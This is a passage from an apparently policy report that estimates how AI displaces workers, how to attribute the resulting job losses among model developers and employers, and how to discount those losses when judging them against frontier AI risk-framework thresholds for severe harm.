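Not every exposed area declined. Autor and colleagues left out the area around San Jose in Silicon Valley, which had been highly exposed through its computer hardware industry, because its high-wage jobs had grown too fast to compare it with other areas.

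The rebound began only after Chinese competition had stopped growing, and competition from AI may not level off in the same way. Suppose AI removes another half point of employment every year and ρ is 0.9. The gap then climbs toward 5 points (0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9)) and stays there as long as the shocks continue, even though the area recovers from each one. If ρ is 0.95, the gap climbs toward 10 points.

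### How the United States recovered

The best evidence for recovery is national data from the United States. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Employment Recovered Unevenly from Last Recession*, the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job fell to about 75 percent between 2009 and 2011, then reached 80 percent in 2019, slightly above its 2007 level. However, about half the states were still below their earlier rates.

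Recovery from the pandemic was much faster. Quartz reported that the labor force participation rate for this age group (the share working or looking for work) took just over three years to return to its earlier peak, compared with more than twelve after 2008. The employment rate was 80.7 percent in March 2023 and, according to Scheid (2026), the same in December 2025. The 2020 layoffs were unusual, though, because many employers closed briefly and then reopened with the same jobs to fill, whereas an insurer that has automated its claims department no longer has those jobs to fill.

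Hall and Kudlyak, in *Why Has the US Economy Recovered So Consistently from Every Recession*, found that over seventy years, once unemployment began to fall after a recession, it consistently dropped by about a tenth of its current level each year. At that rate, unemployment of 10 percent would fall to 9 percent after one year, 8.1 percent after two and just under 4 percent after nine. If 4 percent is normal, half the gap closes in about three and a half years. This is faster than in the model with ρ at 0.9 because the whole unemployment rate shrinks by a tenth each year, not just the gap.

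This is good evidence that American recessions don't permanently raise unemployment. It is weaker evidence about people who stop looking for work, because the unemployment rate doesn't count them. Brookings' *Seven economic facts about prime age labor force participation* reports that men's participation fully recovered after the pandemic but never did after the Great Recession. That rate had already been falling for decades, so the recession can't be the only cause.

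A recovered average also covers a different group of people. Twelve of the thirty birth years in the 25-to-54 group in 2007 had passed 54 by 2019, and twelve younger ones had replaced them. A 50-year-old who lost her job in 2009 and never worked again was no longer counted by the time the figures showed a full recovery.

### Permanent for whom

Suppose the 700,000 office workers in the test case are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 64, and none of them ever regains their old earnings path. After ten years a quarter of them have reached 65, after twenty years half, and after forty years all. If younger people find work as good as the lost jobs, as most young women did after the telephone operators' jobs disappeared, the loss to society shrinks to zero over those forty years even though none of the displaced workers recovers.

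Recovery depends on what happens to young people. Scheid also reported that younger workers were having near-record difficulty finding jobs at the end of 2025, while people aged 25 to 54 were doing well. If AI closed off entry-level work without causing layoffs, people already working would lose nothing, but each new cohort would start with fewer opportunities, so the damage to society could last longer than the damage to any displaced worker.

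A framework that requires harm to be lasting or irremediable therefore has to state whose loss it means, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not do. Anthropic's phrase "fundamental destabilization of global systems" suggests a loss to society. On that reading, the American record counts against including labor harm, unless AI causes a collapse in the value of human work from which later cohorts cannot recover either. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes deaths and grave injuries, which happen to individuals, so it gives some support to counting individuals' lasting losses as well.

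A clear test would name the group and the period. For example, it could require that at least half of the first year's loss remain after ten years among people who held the affected jobs. German men displaced in mass layoffs would barely meet this test, since their loss fell from a little under 30 percent of earnings to 15 percent. Swedish workers whose workplaces closed would not, because only a third of their loss remained. If the group were all Americans aged 25 to 54, the Great Recession would not meet the test either, even though it ended some people's careers.

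## Tracing job losses to AI and to a single model

The estimates of lost earnings, early deaths and struggling towns cover job losses of every kind. To apply them to AI, an assessor needs to know how many people have lost work because of AI and how many of those losses to attribute to the model under review. No official statistic gives either number.

### What employers report

The closest thing to a running count of job losses blamed on AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies the cuts American employers announce. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of them, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same figures. That brought the number blamed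 on AI to 142,393 for the first eleven months of the year and 214,218 since the firm began tracking the category in 2023.

In the test case, employers cut 140,000 office jobs a year. Taken at face value, the 2026 announcements imply a slightly higher rate, about 155,000 a year. But from 2023 to 2025 employers blamed AI for only about 72,000 cuts, about 1 percent of the 7.4 million people they displaced in those years.

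There are good reasons not to take the announcements at face value. November's AI total was more than sixteen times October's, too large a jump to be explained by faster adoption of AI alone. A few large announcements drive the count, and some describe plans that run for years. Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to shrink its supply-chain staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and may do so partly by not replacing people who leave.

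Employers also have a motive to blame layoffs on AI, because a company that says it is automating sounds more modern and better run than one that admits it hired too many people. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that some companies seem to be undoing their pandemic-era hiring or freeing up cash to invest in AI. Even OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs.

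Job cuts made to fund AI spending are hard to classify. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centers has cut those jobs because of AI, but no model does their work. A risk framework tests what a model can do, so it would never detect these losses, however large.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares a Goldman Sachs tally of 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI with 319,000 construction jobs building data centers. The new jobs outnumber the cuts, but few displaced claims examiners will become electricians, and the construction work will last only as long as the data center boom.

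### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records are better evidence than announcements. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up or do, and splits them into five groups. It then compares employment in those groups, by age, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

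Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Had the exposed occupations kept pace with the others, they would have employed 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They employed 89, a shortfall of 19 percent. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown since. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent.

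The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Those already employed did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. In the insurance example, the payroll data suggest an effect on the graduates whom the insurer stopped hiring, with little sign of mass dismissals of examiners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data Anthropic publishes on how people use its Claude models to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percent lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over, and the effect faded steadily with age. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

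The missing jobs are still a small part of the labor market. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so a gap of 21 points comes to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs. That would be 2 million jobs in a national workforce of about 170 million. The true figure is probably far lower, because large firms and exposed occupations are overrepresented among ADP's clients. In a national census survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. Scaling the 2 million down in proportion gives about 340,000 jobs, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The comparison also double-counts anyone who took a less exposed job instead, since that person lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed one.

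### Other causes that fit the same dates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and companies can save money by halting hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people looking for a first job. SIEPR's economists cite two papers finding that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the first rate rises but before ChatGPT's release. To test whether interest rates were responsible, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation had reacted to past rate changes. The adjustment barely changed the 18-point gap between the most and least exposed young workers, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. But the adjustment relies on rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected industries producing goods, so it may miss some of the effect on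 office jobs.

Earlier over-hiring explains part of the pattern. Relative to other occupations, employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose during the pandemic to 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell by 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, leaving 17 that over-hiring can't explain. Excluding technology companies or computer occupations makes little difference, so over-hiring of programmers by software firms can't be the only explanation.

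Education is harder to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrank to 9, and in a second sample it shrank from 19 to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is best at what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of that effect, and the larger figure is closer.

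Remote work may also have made employers less willing to train beginners. Adjusting for remote work did not remove the gap in the ADP data, but Lambert and Schindler found that it explained much of the gap in data from online profiles and job advertisements.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The timing gives a little evidence about the cause. SIEPR's economists note that in versions of the study with stricter controls, the decline in beginners' employment only becomes notable in 2024, when AI models were much better and more companies used them. AI probably explains some of the shortfall that has opened since then but little of the decline in 2022 and 2023.

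### Employers that use AI and employers that don't

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, so a more direct test compares employers that have adopted AI with employers that haven't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does this for Denmark. It uses a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, covering eleven highly exposed occupations, including customer support, clerical work and software development. The study links the survey answers to government records of each person's monthly pay and hours, and compares adopters with similar non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release.

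Two years after the release, chatbots had not measurably changed earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. Young Danes in exposed occupations had fared worse, as in the United States. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, which is evidence against AI as the cause.

The evidence from comparing employers that adopt AI with those that don't is not conclusive. The records end in December 2024, and models have since become able to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The comparison also hides any effect that both groups share. If every insurer hires fewer graduates because it expects better software soon, adopters and non-adopters will look the same. And if an insurer that adopts AI takes customers from one that doesn't, the layoffs will happen at the insurer without AI.

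Firms that adopt AI may be growing for other reasons, which would hide job losses. SIEPR's economists cite a study in which employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms bought AI tools, but firms with money to spend on AI often have money to hire. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) addresses this by using purchasing cycles that firms had set in advance, so the adoption date depends less on how a firm is doing. Adopting firms shifted their demand from entry-level programming work toward experienced people with advanced degrees and knowledge of the company. The result covers only adopting firms and can't show whether entry-level programmers found work elsewhere.

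*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries to compare foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of other companies. The junior share of the workforce fell at the AI adopters' branches, mainly because the number of senior staff rose. The number of juniors fell little, and total employment may have grown slightly. A shrinking junior share is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the number of junior jobs shrinks too.

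### Call centers

If AI is replacing established workers anywhere, call centers are a likely place, because chatbots can do much of the work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, put worldwide headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while other office work kept growing.

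Offshoring is the rival explanation. When an American company moves its support desk to Manila, American call center jobs fall just as they would if a chatbot had replaced the workers. Moving a job does not change the world total, so offshoring can explain a decline in rich countries but not a global one. The evidence from countries that receive these jobs is mixed. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reported that Philippine outsourcing was still expanding and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. That figure includes IT and back-office work, so call center employment could be falling even as the industry grows.

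Some economists think AI could even raise demand for call center workers by making each one more productive. Fortune (2026) compared these workers to radiologists, whose number in the United States has grown 10 percent in a decade, even though the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make them unnecessary.

The size of the harm depends more on where call center workers go next. Revelio found that only 10.8 percent of those who moved on in middle-income countries went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These pay cuts resemble the earnings losses of displaced workers, but the figures include people who left by choice.

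### National statistics

The Yale Budget Lab, a research center that tracks AI's effect on American jobs, measures how fast the mix of occupations is changing across the whole economy. It calculates what share of workers would have to switch occupation for one month's mix to match another's. If examiners fell from 5 to 4 percent of all workers and nurses rose from 5 to 6 percent, that share would be 1 percent. In an article for Brookings, its researchers wrote that large-scale automation should reduce the number of workers in the jobs most at risk, but that they found a broadly stable labor market over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the lab's 14 October update still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

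SIEPR's economists calculate that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Such measures would easily miss the loss of a few hundred thousand entry-level jobs over four years, but would probably detect several million layoffs.

However, more recent evidence suggests that AI may be reducing employment. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes two analyses that the Financial Times reported in November. In one, productivity growth in information, professional services and finance had risen from 2.2 to 5.0 percent a year since 2022. In the other, apparently an internal Goldman Sachs report, unemployment was rising with AI exposure in finance, telecommunications and administration. The Financial Times gave many caveats, including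 that output per worker also rises when a company employs fewer people. Comparing a few industries in one country provides weak evidence, but this kind of evidence would appear first if the effect were spreading to established workers.

### Counting layoffs and missing hires

Layoff notices could provide a better record if they asked about AI. Federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and New York added a question about automation and AI to its own version of the notice in March 2025. In the early months, no employer reported that AI had played a part. Employers that readily cite AI to investors may be more careful on a government form, where the answer could lead to bad publicity or new duties.

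The notices also leave out small layoffs. The federal rule generally applies only when a layoff at one site affects at least 500 workers, or at least 50 workers who make up at least a third of the staff there. The claims examiner's insurer could therefore replace 40 examiners without giving notice under that rule.

Two bills in Congress would require more data on AI's effects on jobs. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their staff every quarter, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* reports that they would have 30 days after each quarter to disclose how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. The Labor Department would publish the results.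 The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

Both bills depend on the employer to state the cause, and the employer may not know it. If the insurer cuts 40 examiners after losing a contract and buying software in the same month, any split of the cuts between the two causes is a guess. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked senators for standard definitions at a hearing in July 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported a more practical standard from Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast, under which a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes. An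 inspector could check that description against what the software does.

Hires that never happen are even harder to trace to AI. The insurer that stops hiring junior examiners has no one to list on a form. The form could ask how many people the company would have hired without the software, but its managers may never have worked that out. At the same hearing, the economist Liya Palagashvili proposed adding workers' occupations to the wage records that employers already file, and linking those records to surveys of which firms use AI. This would detect missing hires without asking employers why they hired fewer people. It is the most useful of these proposals because AI's clearest effect so far is on hiring.

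Whether AI displaces long-serving workers or reduces entry-level hiring affects every later calculation. There is little evidence that AI has displaced many long-serving workers, and it would be a mistake to multiply the estimated losses of such workers by the number of missing entry-level jobs. Studies of people who graduated during recessions are a better guide to what young people lose when those jobs are missing.

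### What one release changes

Even a reliable total of jobs lost to AI would not show how many to attribute to a single model. Courts usually start with but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. By that test, a developer did not cause the examiner's job loss if her insurer would otherwise have bought a rival's model.

People who write AI risk frameworks use a similar idea called marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. In its 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

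There is a strong case for using marginal risk in release decisions, because a developer can only change what depends on its own choice. If three interchangeable models are on sale, withholding one would not keep the examiner in work, and it would deprive other users of something they value.

Marginal risk is a flawed test when several developers rely on it. If three companies have identical models, each can truthfully say that its own release makes no difference, so the test attributes the examiner's job loss to none of them. A regulator deciding about all three at once would have to consider that withholding them all could save her job. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases that add 10,000 layoffs each can all look minor even though they add up to 100,000.

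It is uncertain what would have happened without the release, and the developer with the most to gain usually makes the estimate. If a leading company waits, its competitors may feel less pressure to hurry, so its release may matter more than a list of available substitutes suggests. If rivals would have caught up in a year, the release brings layoffs forward by a year, and the examiner loses about $60,000 in pay.

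The insurer's decision also stands between the model and the layoff. Courts sometimes treat a free and lawful choice by someone else as breaking the chain of responsibility, although a foreseeable choice often doesn't. Here the choice is easy to foresee, especially for a developer that advertises its model as cheaper than staff. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) includes downstream uses and the wider economic setting among the things an organization should specify before it assesses a system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. By that principle, the insurer is mostly responsible for what happens to the examiner, because it decides whether to dismiss,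 retrain or reassign her.

### Dividing 100,000 layoffs among three developers

A hypothetical example shows how much the rules differ. Developers A, B and C sell models that insurers use to process claims, with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market, and insurers dismiss 100,000 workers as a result. The models are partial substitutes. A's is the most capable, and C's handles only simple claims. The table shows how many workers would have lost their jobs if only some of the developers had released a model.

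| Models released | Workers displaced |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A only | 82,000 |
| B only | 72,000 |
| C only | 42,000 |
| A and B | 94,000 |
| A and C | 88,000 |
| B and C | 78,000 |
| A, B and C | 100,000 |

Under the but-for rule, each developer is responsible for the difference between 100,000 layoffs and the total without its own model, which is 22,000 for A, 12,000 for B and 6,000 for C. These shares add up to 40,000. No developer is responsible under the rule for the other 60,000 layoffs, because any two of the models would have been enough to cause them.

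Dividing by market share gives A 50,000, B 30,000 and C 20,000. The Supreme Court of California adopted this method in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about DES, a drug taken by pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Many companies had made the drug, and the daughters could not show whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Layoffs are similarly hard to trace where claims software switches between several models. But A, B and C do not sell identical products, as the DES manufacturers did.

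The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, handles such differences. It imagines the developers releasing their models one at a time, gives each the extra layoffs its arrival causes, and averages over every possible order. In general, for n parties,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is party i's share, S is any group of other parties that could have released before i, |S| is the number of parties in S, and v(S) is the number of workers displaced when only the parties in S have released. The fraction is the proportion of all release orders in which exactly the parties in S come before i.

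Three developers can arrive in six orders. A comes first in two of them and adds 82,000 layoffs each time. When A comes second, it adds 22,000 after B (94,000 − 72,000) or 46,000 after C (88,000 − 42,000). A comes third in the other two orders and adds 22,000 each time. A's share is the average of these six numbers, 46,000. The same calculation gives B 36,000 and C 18,000, so the three shares add up to 100,000.

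B's share of the job losses is larger than its market share because its model could have displaced 72,000 workers by itself. A made most of the sales, but B would have been a good replacement for A. Market share does not reflect this, and it also leaves out models that a developer gives away, which may have many users but no sales.

The calculation can include employers as a fourth party. Nobody loses a job without their decisions, so v is zero for any group that excludes them. Their Shapley share is 63,000, and the developers' shares fall to 18,000, 13,000 and 6,000. The result is the same whether the insurers count as one party or many, as long as each faces the same choice of models.

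| Rule | A | B | C | Employers | Total assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for, developers only | 22,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | Not counted | 40,000 |
| Market share | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | Not counted | 100,000 |
| Shapley value, developers only | 46,000 | 36,000 | 18,000 | Not counted | 100,000 |
| Shapley value, employers included | 18,000 | 13,000 | 6,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |

Shapley's rule is the only one that always assigns the whole total, treats identical contributors identically, gives nothing to a party that adds nothing, and gives consistent answers when two harms are added. But it needs far more information than the other rules, because seven of the eight cases in the list of possible releases never happened and someone has to estimate each of them. Market share needs only sales figures, but they must be for claims processing specifically, since a company that dominates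 chatbots may sell little to insurers. None of the announcements, layoff notices or bills would supply either kind of data unless employers had to name the product that replaced the work.

The choice between these rules could decide whether the test case counts as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. If 700,000 workers lose a total of $200 billion and the loss is divided among developers in the proportions above, A's part is $100 billion by market share, $92 billion by the Shapley value, $44 billion by the but-for rule and $36 billion when employers are also assigned a portion. The total reaches the definition's "hundreds of billions of dollars", but no single developer's part does.

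The more defensible method is to compare the whole harm with the threshold, then use the but-for figure to judge what holding back this particular model would achieve. Dividing the harm first would be inconsistent with how people judge other dangers. If a model helped a terrorist kill 3,000 people, no safety team would attribute two-thirds of the deaths to the terrorist and report only 1,000 for the model. California's law likewise requires only that a model contribute to the harm. Proportional shares are better suited to deciding who pays. If Congress created the fund for displaced workers that Frazier proposes, market share would be a workable way to split the bill among AI companies, and the Shapley value would be fairer if anyone could calculate it.

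## Adding up the losses over time

OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions of dollars" is a single sum, but displaced workers lose income over decades. Economists make the two comparable by converting the losses into a present value, which is what they are worth today. The result depends on the discount rate, and a difference of a few percentage points can determine whether a harm reaches the threshold.

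### How discounting works

If Lₜ is the loss in year t and r is the yearly discount rate, the present value of losses that last T years is:

PV = L₁ ÷ (1 + r) + L₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + L_T ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ

At a 5 percent discount rate, $100 lost a year from now counts as about $95 today, because $95 invested at 5 percent would grow to about $100 by then. If the loss is the same amount L every year, the sum simplifies to L × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ] ÷ r. If the loss never ends, the present value is L ÷ r. The table applies these formulas to a loss of $10,000 a year.

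| Discount rate | Lasting 20 years | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200,000 | No limit |
| 2% | $164,000 | $500,000 |
| 3% | $149,000 | $333,000 |
| 5% | $125,000 | $200,000 |
| 7% | $106,000 | $143,000 |

Cutting the discount rate from 7 to 2 percent raises the twenty-year figure by about half and makes the permanent one 3.5 times as large. The twenty-year column suits individual workers, whose earnings losses end by retirement, while the permanent column suits a loss that every new generation inherits. If AI cost a country's workers $10 billion a year forever, the present value would be $500 billion at 2 percent, well above OpenAI's threshold, and $143 billion at 7 percent, arguably below it.

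The $200 billion total in the test case of 700,000 office workers is undiscounted. At a 3 percent discount rate, the claims examiner's loss falls from $290,000 to $229,000 and the group's total falls to about $160 billion. At 7 percent, the figures are $175,000 and about $123 billion. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the undiscounted total only just reaches the threshold and both discounted totals miss it. OpenAI doesn't mention discounting in its footnote. Discounting would hardly matter for a cyberattack that does its damage in a week, but it matters a lot for losses spread over twenty years, because without it an assessor would treat a dollar lost in 2046 as equal to a dollar lost tomorrow.

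### Choosing the rate

There are two main ways to set a discount rate for public decisions. One uses the return that the money could earn elsewhere, such as the yield on government bonds. The other asks how much less a dollar of spending is worth to society if it comes later, and usually relies on a rule named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who published its basis in 1928:

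r = δ + μg

- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, which is how much less a person's wellbeing counts just because it comes a year later.
- μ (mu) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

The μg term discounts future money because people will probably be richer by then. The δ term would apply even if they were no richer, which is why philosophers object to it. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible", since a year of suffering is just as bad if it happens later. Economists who defend a positive δ reply that people prefer to have good things sooner, and that a rate of zero could require people today to make enormous sacrifices for tiny gains that last forever.

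The British Treasury recently had this question reviewed by two economists. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, reported that some theories of welfare require δ to be zero, while others allow a positive value, and that good evidence on what the public prefers is scarce. They kept the Treasury's existing figure of 0.5 percent. Their other changes were larger:

| Component | Old value | Recommended value |
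|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Value of extra money as people get richer (μ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Result before adjusting for a project's own risk | 2.5% | 1.875% |

The disaster adjustment lowers the rate because money set aside now would be especially valuable in a deep slump. Freeman and Groom rounded the result up to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. They then added 1 percentage point, making 3 percent, because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. The government has since cut its main rate from 3.5 to 3 percent and, according to the University of York (2026), accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full.

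The dispute over the discount rate δ has little effect on the estimated value of one worker's loss. Lowering the rate from 3 to 2.5 percent raises the present value of a twenty-year loss by about 5 percent, but it raises the present value of a loss a hundred years away by more than 60 percent. The choice of rate therefore matters mainly if AI does damage that later generations inherit.

The growth term causes more trouble for AI. If AI raised consumption growth to 5 percent a year, the new British formula would give a discount rate of 6.25 percent (0.5 + 1.25 × 5 − 0.5) before any adjustment for risk, and the examiner's later losses would count for much less. Later losses are discounted for growth because people will be richer, but she will not be, so her loss would look smaller the more AI enriched everyone else.

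Freeman and Groom avoid this by leaving fairness out of the discount rate and instead giving more weight to poorer people's losses. For projects large enough to change the growth rate, they recommend estimating the effects on people's welfare directly rather than relying on a standard discount rate. An AI system that displaced millions of workers would surely belong in that group.

They also recommend a lower rate, 1.5 percent, for projects that protect society in its worst years, such as preparing for pandemics. A safeguard against AI job losses would fit that description only if the layoffs came with a general economic decline. If AI made the country richer while some workers lost their livelihoods, its benefits would come in years that were good on average.

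American guidance has moved in the other direction. In 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its instructions for analyzing regulations, and set a standard discount rate of 2 percent. The draft had proposed 1.7 percent, which W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt economist who reviewed it, thought was too low (Viscusi 2024). OMB withdrew the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought 2025) restored the 1992 version of the companion guide for federal programs.

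The 2003 circular requires agencies to use discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate approximates what savers earn, and the higher rate approximates what businesses earn on investment before tax. OMB's regulatory office, OIRA, uses only 7 percent for its running total of regulatory costs. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* explains that a permanent cost of $200 million a year has a present value of $2.9 billion under this method. At 2 percent, the present value would be $10 billion.

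A 3 percent discount rate is the better choice for lost wages, because most of the money would have gone on rent, food and other household spending rather than into business investment. It is also the new British rate.

### How many workers it takes

The best starting point for a threshold calculation is the loss of 1.4 to 2.8 years of pay that Davis and von Wachter measured after mass layoffs. They already discounted these figures at 5 percent over twenty years, so discounting them again would be a mistake.

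A worker earning $60,000 loses $84,000 to $168,000. A million such workers would lose $84 billion to $168 billion, and the total would reach $200 billion at between 1.2 and 2.4 million workers. The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *Does Regulation Kill Jobs?*, mentions research that put the social cost of a lost job at around $100,000. At that figure, the total would reach $200 billion at about 2 million workers.

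| Assumption, for a worker earning $60,000 | Loss per worker | Workers needed for $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of pay for 10 years, discounted at 3% | $51,000 | 3.9 million |
| 1.4 years of pay (unemployment below 6%) | $84,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1.7 years of pay (average) | $102,000 | 2.0 million |
| 15% of pay for 20 years, discounted at 3% | $134,000 | 1.5 million |
| 2.8 years of pay (unemployment above 8%) | $168,000 | 1.2 million |
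| The claims examiner's loss, discounted at 3% | $229,000 | 0.9 million |

The most likely losses for office workers are 10 to 15 percent of earnings for ten years or more. Unless they last much longer than a decade, these losses fall in the upper half of the table, where reaching the threshold would take roughly 2 to 4 million displaced workers.

Ordinary layoffs may already pass that mark. American employers displaced 3.3 million long-serving workers from 2023 to 2025. If each had earned $60,000 and lost 1.4 years of pay, the total would be about $277 billion. That is probably too high, because many of those workers were not in mass layoffs, but even half would be $139 billion in three years. A total for AI therefore needs a stated period and should include only the losses that AI adds. Employers have blamed AI for about 214,000 announced job cuts since 2023, which would come to $18 billion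 to $36 billion on the same assumptions, less than a fifth of the threshold.

Whether losses reach a dollar threshold also depends on how much the workers earn. A call center worker in a poorer country might earn $6,000 a year. Ten times as many of these workers, 12 to 24 million, would have to be affected for losses to reach $200 billion, though each would lose the same share of their income.

### When one person's loss is another's gain

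So far the calculation has counted only what workers lose. Suppose the examiner's insurer pays $10,000 a year to run software that does her old job. The insurer saves $50,000 a year, which goes to its owners or, through lower premiums, to its customers. She now earns $45,000 at the clinic, $15,000 less than before, and the clinic gets work worth about what it pays her. Gross accounting counts only the losses, so it records a cost of $15,000 a year. Net accounting subtracts the losses from the gains and records a benefit of $35,000 a year.

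Economists call money that moves from one person to another a transfer, and standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't count it as a cost to society. Equitable Growth (2023), a Washington research organization, objected to this practice when OMB was revising Circular A-4. Its example was a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food assistance, in which billions of dollars in cuts appeared only as a transfer from the people who would lose benefits to the federal government. The main comparison of costs and benefits therefore left out the harm the cuts would have done to those people.

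Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center raised another objection in November 2026. In an article excerpted by Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, they argued that the required analysis gives no useful guidance on a large share of these rules, and that those rules should be exempt from it. Both objections apply to AI layoffs, where the main question is also who gains and who loses.

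Part of a displaced worker's loss is lost output rather than a transfer to someone else. *Social Costs of Jobs Lost Due to Environmental Regulations* (Bartik, 2013) estimates the cost to society as a whole at 8 to 32 percent of the earnings attached to the lost job. The figure is well below 100 percent because workers find other jobs, their extra free time has some value, and employers benefit when wages fall.

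For a $60,000 job that would have lasted twenty years, 8 to 32 percent comes to between $71,000 and $286,000 at a 3 percent discount rate. *The Social Value of Job Loss and Its Effect on the Costs*, a 2015 article, likewise put the cost in the hundreds of thousands of dollars per job. So subtracting employers' gains from lower wages doesn't make the cost disappear. Bartik's range includes all of Davis and von Wachter's estimates of what the workers lose. But Bartik did not subtract the benefits of the regulations that eliminated the jobs; he counted those benefits separately. The equivalent for AI would be the value of cheaper claims handling, which could easily exceed the workers' loss.

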